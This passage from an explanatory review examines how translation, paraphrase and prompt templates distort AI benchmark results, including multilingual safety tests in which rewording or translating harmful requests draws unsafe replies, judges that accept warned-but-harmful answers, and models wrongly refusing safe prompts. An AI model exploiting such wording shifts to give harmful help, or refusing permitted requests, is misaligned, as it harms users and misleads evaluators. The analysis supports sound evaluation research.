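Another 274 translations across all seven sets, 1.2% of the total, passed every format check even though the text was still in English. Most came from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Al Sahili and colleagues excluded them from comparisons between languages.

It is less certain whether the remaining translations kept their meaning. Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, compared each translation with its source and judged that 99.6% had preserved the intent or the mathematics. But when it labelled each version separately, it labelled 6.7% of the prompts it had called harmful in English as benign in translation. The 6.7% overstates the damage, because the model matches the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points on translations, which suggests that translation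 changed the character of a few per cent of the items. The 99.6% is probably too high, like GPT-4o's 100% approval of 119 rewritten Chinese exam items. Al Sahili and colleagues have designed a check by bilingual people but have no results from it yet.

Translation damage of a few per cent is too small to explain the largest differences between languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unsafe prompts was fairly steady across languages, but it wrongly refused 13 to 24% of the safe prompts outside English, compared with 6.4% in English. Some smaller differences are more doubtful because the testers cut every reply to a safety prompt at 768 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing. Shortened replies contain less detail and so get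 lower harmfulness scores, which makes a model look safer in those languages.

### Judges that read many languages

Government AI institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged the replies, and human annotators checked its verdicts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. Most often, this was because the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A judge that makes this mistake will overrate a model's safety in any language where the model tends to answer that way, even if the judge understands the language well.

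Human verdicts have their own problems. Most languages had few annotators. The Cantonese annotators worked in Canada, where the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a request meant to test copyright violation was lawful there.

Other checks found little or no decline outside English. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), one native speaker per language rated 400 replies on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave exactly the same rating for 85% of replies in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. But agreement did not decline when measured by weighted κ, which gives partial credit for close ratings and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It was 0.72 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.73 in Hindi.

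A low figure for one language can also depend on a few items. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers review 320 verdicts in each of five Indian languages. Agreement was noticeably lower only in Telugu, where reviewers rejected 68 verdicts. In all 68, the judge had labeled the response a refusal and the reviewer considered it compliance. Four of the 16 prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 rejections.

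High raw agreement can be just as misleading. If 97 of 100 replies are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal agrees with people 97% of the time but never detects a harmful reply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern when six judges rated the same material in six languages. For some types of harm, a judge's verdicts matched across languages almost every time, but agreement corrected for chance was very low.

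An older workaround is to translate each reply into English before judging it. Deng and colleagues did this, as did Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) in *All Languages Matter*. The judge then doesn't need to read Bengali, but the extra translation can soften or garble the reply.

### Models that are least safe in English

Those two studies also produced the best-known multilingual safety tests. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 315 English prompts, most of them opening lines from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model. Native speakers translated them into nine languages. XSafety, by Wang and colleagues, has 2,800 items in each of ten languages. Google Translate produced the first drafts, and professional translators changed 15.5% of them in a first round of proofreading and 3.4% in a second. Both studies found that models from 2023 were less safe outside English.

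Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that this is not true of every model. They gave MultiJail to 16 models from five companies, most of them at four settings that control how random the replies are. That made 61 configurations and 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 judged. To separate the possible causes of an unsafe reply, they fitted this model:

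Pr(safe) = σ(α_i · [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here θ_j is the general safety of configuration j, and δ_jL adjusts it for language L. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, and τ_iL is the further difficulty that L adds to prompt i alone. The factor α_i reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. With α = 1, θ = 1 and β = 0, for example, the chance of a safe reply is 73% in English and 38% in a language with δ = 0, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1.

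English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, or for 6 of the 16 models if each model is counted once. The 22 include every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For its non-reasoning versions, which answer without working through the request first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Failure to understand the language explains little of the difference. About 4% of Grok's Javanese replies showed such a failure, and the share was lower in Swahili and Bengali. Removing these replies changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

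Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that translation artifacts produced the reversal. They argue that if translated prompts were unfamiliar to the models, replies should be less safe outside English, but the replies were safer. That argument covers only artifacts caused by unfamiliarity. A translation that blurs the harmful purpose makes a model look safer, as the dialect prompts in AIR-Bench did. Many of the prompts also began as attempts to provoke an English-speaking model, so they may work best in English.

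They next argue that all the models received the same prompts, so a fault in the prompts is unlikely to affect some families and not others. But the same fault can have very different effects on different models. Suppose translation makes a quarter of the requests too vague to draw a harmful answer. A model that gives unsafe replies to 36% of English requests would drop to 27%, while a model that starts at 4% would drop to 3%. The first model would show a clear reversal, but a slight weakness in the other language could easily hide the second model's one-point drop.

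The remaining argument is that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ. But τ measures how prompts differ within a language, after the model has removed whatever affects the whole language. If every Bengali translation were a little milder than the English, the effect would appear in γ and δ, and translation quality could have zero correlation with τ. The English reversal is also a difference between whole languages, so it appears in γ and δ too. The quality scores are also rough. For Chinese, the average correlation between automatic scores and a native speaker's ratings was 0.09. The native speakers' ratings had almost no correlation with τ either, but errors that make a prompt look safer can cancel out errors that make it look more dangerous.

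Individual translation errors did matter. Native speakers rated 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably faulty. Together these made up 11% of the translations, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97%. Zhang and colleagues traced six of the highest values of τ to severe mistranslations, including the hot-wired car, for which only 43% of the Bengali replies counted as safe. All six made the models look *less* safe in translation. A mistranslation that helped produce the reversal would have a negative τ, so a search among the highest values would miss it. Some faults were already in the English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number.

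Other evidence in the study supports the reversal better than the three arguments do. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of replies from the reversed configurations and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language. A request made vague by translation would more often get a harmless answer than a refusal. The gap between English and Bengali for non-reasoning Grok is also large, at 16.6 points. Even if 11% of the Bengali prompts were faulty and every fault turned an unsafe reply into a safe one, the faults would account for only 11 of those points. So Grok probably does refuse less often in English than in Bengali, though translation may have exaggerated the gap.

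XSafety gives mixed support for the reversal. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe both test sets as English-authored. Wang and colleagues took 13 of XSafety's 14 categories from a Chinese benchmark, so most of its English items are translations. English authorship therefore cannot explain the result on XSafety, which counts in favour of the reversal. However, eight Grok configurations showed the reversal only on the other test set, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. Whether English is a model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the test.

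### Changing the language of one part of a request

Translating a whole prompt changes everything in it at once. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which part of a request is in another language. They split each harmful request into the action requested, such as "write a script", and its topic. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions, and the connecting words stayed in English. The main comparison is between a version with only the action in Chinese or Spanish and a version with only the topic in that same language. Both come from the same request, so differences between requests cancel out.

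The table shows the difference in refusal rate between the two versions, in percentage points with 95% intervals. A minus sign means the difference is in the opposite direction.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

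The planned test covered Gemini and DeepSeek. Three of their four intervals exclude zero, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mistral's Spanish result did remain significant, and a second judge put it at 12.1 points. However, Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so the Mistral result needs a new test. The two parts also differ in length, averaging 5 and 14 characters in Chinese, so the difference in results may come from the amount of foreign text as well as its position.

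The study measured refusal and unsafe compliance separately, and the judges were more reliable on refusal. In a pilot, switching judges raised the share of Gemini's replies labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. Human reviewers later checked 185 replies from the main experiment. The two judges agreed with the reviewers on 182 and 183 replies for refusal, and on 178 and 177 for unsafe compliance. Changing the judge affected the differences between versions less than the absolute rates. For Gemini and DeepSeek, those differences moved by at most 1.1 points. The treatment of empty replies mattered about as much. Gemini returned nothing for ten of the prompts in the nine versions, and counting those as failures to refuse would have inflated its two differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

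### Sensitive items lost at the quality gates

Zhou and colleagues started with a pool of 300 harmful requests from two English benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, that a team with some of the same members had assembled for an earlier study of rewording. They analysed the 190 requests that passed two checks. First, at least two of three language models had to agree on where the parts of a request begin and end. Then a language model had to find that all nine versions of the request kept its original intent and could be read as a sentence.

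| Source group | Sampled | After the first gate | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| AdvBench, mixed subjects | 69 | 60 | 56 |
| Other HarmBench groups | 118 | 100 | 92 |
| All | 300 | 245 | 190 |

Google's translation system processed every item, and in a separate trial GPT-4o declined only one of the 300 requests. The losses came instead from the model that checked intent, which failed differently on the two groups.

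It rejected 207 of the 252 copyright prompts for losing the original intent. These included 24 of the 28 all-English versions, which were identical to the originals and so could not have lost their intent. For the chemical and biological requests, it mostly returned empty replies. The 14 that were dropped at this stage accounted for 105 of the 117 missing verdicts in the whole set of harmful requests. A safety filter is the most likely cause, though the study doesn't establish this. Because the rule counted a missing verdict on a translated version as a failure, the study provides almost no evidence about chemical and biological requests, which are a main concern of dangerous-capability evaluations.

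These losses are visible only because Zhou and colleagues counted the items by their original source. The pool also had broader labels, under which nearly all the copyright requests counted as "physical harm". The number of requests with that label fell from 79 to 15, but a reader who saw only those totals would not learn that more than half of the 79 were about copyright.

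## Paraphrasing test items

Unlike a translation, a paraphrase keeps the test item's language and should change only its *surface form*, meaning its wording and layout, without changing its meaning. Most benchmarks present each item in one wording, its *canonical form*. Some testers paraphrase items to find out whether a model can handle the different ways people phrase the same question. Others suspect that the model was trained on the canonical form and hope that new wording will stop it from relying on a memorised answer.

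A language model usually writes the paraphrases. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep every number and condition, then uses a program to check that the numbers in the two versions match. Back-translation needs no such instructions, because translating an item into another language and back changes its wording. People can also write paraphrases by hand, or correct a model's attempts. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers compared each paraphrase with its original and rewrote the bad ones. Their instructions listed common errors, such as a flipped negation, a changed number, a missing name or a reversed comparison.

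### One question, three bad paraphrases

Take the question "A library opens from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and closes for an hour at lunch. How many hours a week is it open?" The answer is 35.

| Paraphrase | Right answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "A library opens for seven hours a day, Monday to Friday. How many hours a week is that?" | 35 | Easier, with one step of the calculation gone |
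| "A library opens at 9 a.m. and closes at 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. How many hours a week is it open?" | 40 | The lunch break is missing, but the key still says 35 |
| "A library opens from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. After you subtract an hour a day for lunch, how many hours a week is it open?" | 35 | A hint about the method |

A program that compares numerals would reject the first paraphrase, which no longer contains the numerals 9 and 5. It would pass the second, the only one whose answer key is wrong, because "an hour" contains no numeral. A check on whether the answer is still 35 would reject only the second.

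*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an automatic rewrite added "in the United States" to the question "At what age can you vote?", making the original answer wrong.

Automatic checks work better for some kinds of paraphrase than for others. For *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people rate 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models, then built filters to imitate the ratings. People accepted 93% of the paraphrases that passed the filters when the task was to make a sentence more formal, but only 43% when it was to switch between active and passive voice. (People also rejected paraphrases for sounding unnatural or making extra edits, so not all of the other 57% changed the meaning.) Language models are lenient when they check paraphrases, too. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that the models often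 accepted paraphrases so abstract that they read like riddles.

### Thirty-four models on reworded benchmarks

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage). They tested 34 models, ranging from under 1 billion parameters to Mistral Large, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

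Average accuracy was about 59% on the original wording and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may cover slightly different sets of questions. Six of the models scored about 24% on the original wording, no better than guessing among four options. Paraphrasing could hardly lower their scores, so the other models must have lost somewhat more than five points on average. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on random mixtures of the wordings, five did about the same and one did worse. The typical model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions.

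The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at most about one pair of models in 20 swapped order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and rankings of models this far apart tend to agree, as they did for translated tests.

Nobody checked these paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning because scores averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth, but the scores would also match if both were equally damaged. They also prompted GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Many multiple-choice questions are fragments, such as "A kitchen scale measures", that the options complete. A paraphrase that completes the sentence itself may give the answer away or leave no option that fits.

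### Why scores drop

Scores can drop on paraphrased items because the model memorised the original wording, because the paraphrase changed the meaning, or because the model's understanding is fragile and it can solve a problem in some words but not in others. Studies often favour one explanation without ruling out the rest. *LastingBench* (2025) treats a sharp drop on rephrased questions as a sign of memorisation, while *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) allows for either memorisation or brittleness. Lunardi and colleagues suspect memorisation because more models lost points on the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. With only six benchmarks, that trend (a correlation of −0.33) was not statistically significant.

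Memorised wording can only inflate the scores of models that have seen the test, whereas damaged items also hurt models that haven't. Sun and colleagues used this difference. They chose ten models, of 3 to 34 billion parameters, that showed no sign of contamination under three detection methods. They tested these clean models on original and altered benchmarks, then deliberately trained them on the originals and tested them again. Each way of altering a benchmark got two scores:

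fidelity = share of items on which the clean model gets the same result in both versions

resistance = share of altered items on which the clean and the contaminated model get the same result

One study scored 20 methods for reducing contamination on fidelity, the share of results that stay the same in uncontaminated models, and resistance, a measure of how little contamination changes the results. An ideal method would score 1 on both, but none of the 20 did well on both. Translating MMLU into Chinese and back had a fidelity of 0.872, so it changed 12.8% of results in models that had no memorised wording to lose. Its resistance after mild contamination was 0.886, compared with 0.882 for the unaltered benchmark, so it did almost nothing to stop contaminated models from benefiting.

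Memorisation also extends beyond exact wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, much as exact copies did. A model that does equally well on paraphrases may therefore still have trained on the test. For programming problems, *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a useful control, which compares plain rewording with rewrites that change the task. On one benchmark, plain rewording did not lower the accuracy of a group of Qwen 2.5 models, while changing the task lowered it by 11.8% in relative terms. If the new tasks were no harder, this suggests that the models had memorised solutions more than wording.

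The best evidence for fragile understanding is that rewording a question can make a model's wrong answer right as well as its right answer wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but for up to 23% of questions a model's majority result across the wordings differed from its result on the original. Memorised wording can explain why a model fails a paraphrase, but not why it fails the original and solves the paraphrase, although a hint or a simplification in the paraphrase could.

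Faulty paraphrases probably also contributed to these results. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they reviewed. If most of those were faulty, they could explain all of GPT-4.1's drop from 94.0% on the original questions to an average of 89.7% across wordings. Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 approved it too, and concluded that their findings still held. That is true for Llama-3 8B, whose mismatches fell only from 13.7% of questions to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1-mini's mismatches fell by about half, from 2.7% to 1.4%, so bad paraphrases may have caused much of the apparent instability in stronger models.

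Comparing models on the same paraphrases also helps. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways and recorded each model's largest loss. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 and most of the open-weight models lost less than 1. If paraphrasing had damaged many questions, the other models should have suffered too, so GPT-5's loss looks more like fragility, though GPT-5 was run only once and with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language, which would hide some fragility.

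Scoring can also cause a drop. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that results varied much less across prompts when a language model judged the answers, because rigid matching had rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

Faulty rewordings distort results most when a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in the original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of being faulty, 64% of problems would have at least one faulty version, enough to cause a fall of that size even in a model that understood every problem. Only language models checked the rewordings. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness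 of four books is split into smaller questions, and Phi-4 fails it, replying that it lacks information. The paper prints this version in shortened form, and the printed text contains none of the measurements. Of the study's 32 kinds of rewording, this one did the most harm, making 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong.

### Harmful requests in five forms

Safety tests usually put each harmful request to a model in a single English wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in five forms: the original, a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, English with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered at temperature 0, which minimises randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and its verdicts on unsafe compliance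 agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 (κ = 0.86).

Across the five models, an average of 12.4% of replies to the original form were unsafe, compared with 7.9% to 12.5% for the other forms. In 20 comparisons of a model's unsafe rate on the original form with its rate on another form, the other form's rate was significantly higher, statistically, in only one (GPT-4o-mini in Chinese) and significantly lower in five.

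But the requests that got unsafe replies differed from one form to another. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests got a safe reply in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest share. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

| Form | Requests with an unsafe reply | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 14.9% |
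| Back-translated paraphrase | 53 | 14.3% |
| Chinese translation | 29 | 7.8% |
| English with Chinese noun phrases | 24 | 6.5% |
| Indirect question | 27 | 7.3% |
| At least one of the five | 103 | 27.8% |

Every new form had a lower unsafe rate than the original, but together the new forms drew unsafe responses to 48 of the 315 requests (15%) that Gemini had handled safely in the original form. Those 48 are 13.0% of all 370 requests.

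The last row is a *union*, the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply in at least one form. Adding forms can raise this share but never lower it, and the share would rise even if wording made no difference. For example, a model that gave an unsafe reply to any request at random 5% of the time would reach 23% after five attempts with identical wording.

Zhou and colleagues first answer this objection with repeat runs, which measure how much the replies vary by chance. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the original form of every request five times. The wording of the replies varied, but none changed from safe to unsafe. The two models had given new unsafe replies to 9.2% and 6.2% of requests across the five forms, so chance explains very little of their increase. The researchers did no repeat runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase.

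Zhou and colleagues also compared the unions with what five independent measurements would produce. For Gemini, independence predicts 1 − (0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927), or about 42%, but the observed union was 27.8%. Across the models, independence predicts 26% to 58%, and the observed unions were 12% to 28%. They conclude that the increase does not come from sampling several times. This is weaker evidence than the repeat runs, because chance alone can also produce a union below the independent figure. Suppose half the requests never get an unsafe reply and the other half get one 30% of the time at random. Each form would have an unsafe rate of 15%, and the union of five would be 42%, while independence would predict 56%.

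The judge model rated 92% to 94% of the translated, mixed and back-translated requests as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Softened requests therefore explain part of the low unsafe rate for indirect questions. Leaving out the requests that had lost their intent lowered Gemini's union only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same model judged both intent and safety, so its mistakes could affect both. However, it compared each reply with the *original* request, so a harmless answer to a garbled request should have counted as safe, which would lower the union.

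As a control, Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe prompts from XSTest through the same procedure. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts got an answer in their original form but a refusal in at least one other. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 18.0%, about three times its 6.2% rate of new unsafe replies. The two sets of prompts cover different subjects, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but rewording seems to make these models less predictable in both directions, not just less safe. The union across wordings is the relevant figure for someone worried about a determined user who tries several, while the average is more informative about people who ask once.

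The size of the union also depends on which forms the testers chose. Three of the four new forms came from the same machine-translation system, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the fourth, the indirect questions. The translation system's habits may make models fail on the same requests in all three of its forms, which hardly represent how people phrase things. Without the translated forms, adding the indirect questions to the originals still raised the unsafe share by 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.1 for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that three forms recover 85% of the union on average, but that union covers only these five forms, and a sixth could enlarge it.

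## Prompt templates, generated variants and answer extraction

A model's score can change even when the wording of every item stays the same, because the prompt template surrounds each item with text that should not make it easier or harder. This text includes instructions, labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", the characters that separate these parts, and often a few solved examples, called few-shot examples.

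Early measurements found that the choice of template mattered a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon on 53 tasks, using templates that differed only in capitalization, spacing, separators and the style of option labels. With ten templates per task, the median gap between the best and worst templates was 7.5 points. The largest gap they report is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Changing the template could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one template, the other led by at least two points with a different template about 14% of the time.

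Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions given to models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. Those are extreme cases from some 20,000 pairs per task (each task had roughly 200 instructions), and they tested each instruction on only 100 items, so chance alone would produce some odd rankings. Still, the instructions made a statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 tasks.

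### Templates and more recent models

Much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua and colleagues tried 12 templates on ARC's harder science questions. They first used a common scoring method that ignores the model's written reply and takes the option the model gives the highest probability. With that method, the accuracy of the open-weight, 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

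Individual answers varied more between templates than the averages did. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 graduate-level science questions, and only 52% of the questions got the same mark with all 12 templates.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to layout, though not immune. Romanou and colleagues added stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of these changes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. Adding text such as a persona or an emotional phrase lowered GPT-5's score more, by 4.8 points. These are again worst results from single runs, so ordinary variation inflates the drops a little.

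In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5's score on 1,037 law-school admission questions ranged from 98.6% to 98.8% across three different prompts, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.8% to 98.0%. But scores this close to 100% have little room to vary. *PentestEval* (2025) is a harder test, which measures how well models carry out the stages of an authorised attack on a computer system. Rewording its templates changed the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen-Max by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores by 0.16. The study tried only one rewording of each template, and some of GPT-4o's scores were as low as 0.27, so a change of 0.07 would be about a quarter of the original score.

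Recent papers still report large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between few-shot examples can move accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that sensitivity ranged from near zero to large enough to dominate the average score, and proposes measuring how much of it comes from failures to follow the required output format. Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability tests. For safety tests, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes template sensitivity as a concern that needs testing because it has not yet been demonstrated.

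### New numbers in old problems

Testers who suspect that a model has memorised a benchmark can turn the questions themselves into templates. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 problems from GSM8K. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with slots, gave every slot a range of allowed values, and added conditions such as divisibility so that answers stayed whole numbers. A program then filled the slots to make 50 variants of each problem. The researchers checked ten variants per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved.

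Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them.

| Model | 100 original problems | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 |

Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, but fell when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination. They also hypothesized more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

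Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, offered two more ordinary explanations, harder arithmetic and chance. One of the original problems describes a child's 62 toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The solver adds the three known numbers and subtracts the sum from the total:

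62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14

The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can never produce the original problem. A typical variant would be:

345 − (87 + 64 + 58) = 136

The reasoning is the same, but the sums are longer and involve more carrying. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models correctly added numbers of various lengths, then estimated the chance of getting all three operations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920, or about 82%, with the template's ranges and about 87% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates concern a single template, so they show that slot ranges can produce a drop of this size, but not that they caused the drop on the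 benchmark.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected arithmetic errors as an explanation for the drop in accuracy. They extracted the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution contains four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. So arithmetic errors explain only a small part of the drop for this model.

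### How much of the drop is chance

Most of the chance error comes from the original problems, because there are only 100 of them. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88, which gives a 95% interval from about 80% to 93%, and its score on the variants lies inside that interval. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference between the originals and the variants. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and one did better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because the published table lists the same variant scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, and likewise for Llama 3 8B. Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general decline across groups of models.

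Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who truly understood a problem would solve it whatever names it used, so they do not treat the solver's answers as random draws. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their argument is a reason to mark a model down when its answers vary between variants of a problem. But the claim that scores fell depends on comparing two averages, one of which is based on 100 problems, and that comparison has to allow for chance.

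The separate tests may also have missed real declines. Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so they could not compare each problem with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models to make that comparison and found a significant change in eight.

They also measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their logarithms:

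γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the toy problem, γ is about 5.1 in the original and 8.0 in the variant above. Over the whole benchmark, the variants contained significantly larger numbers than the originals. After the researchers allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. This doesn't show that number size caused those four changes, because a test on 100 problems can easily miss a moderate effect. Larger numbers had little or no effect on several models. One of these was Gemma 2 9B, which fits the high accuracy of its equations.

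Długosz and colleagues rewrote the few-shot solutions in four other formats, two in ordinary language and two as computer code. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant in any of the four formats. The decline that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported therefore depends partly on the format of the examples. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

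Later work that reuses the templates can have the same shift in numbers. *LPDS* (2026), a robustness study, lengthened the templates' lists of names and objects but kept the original number ranges.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

In the original study, adding a detail that should not affect the answer lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the plain variants to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. One problem about picking kiwis included the detail that five were a bit smaller than average, and o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five.

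*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new detail for each of 945 variants. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the details irrelevant. In one rejected problem, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This plausibly changes the player's total, but the answer key had stayed the same. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy was at most two points lower than on the plain variants, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

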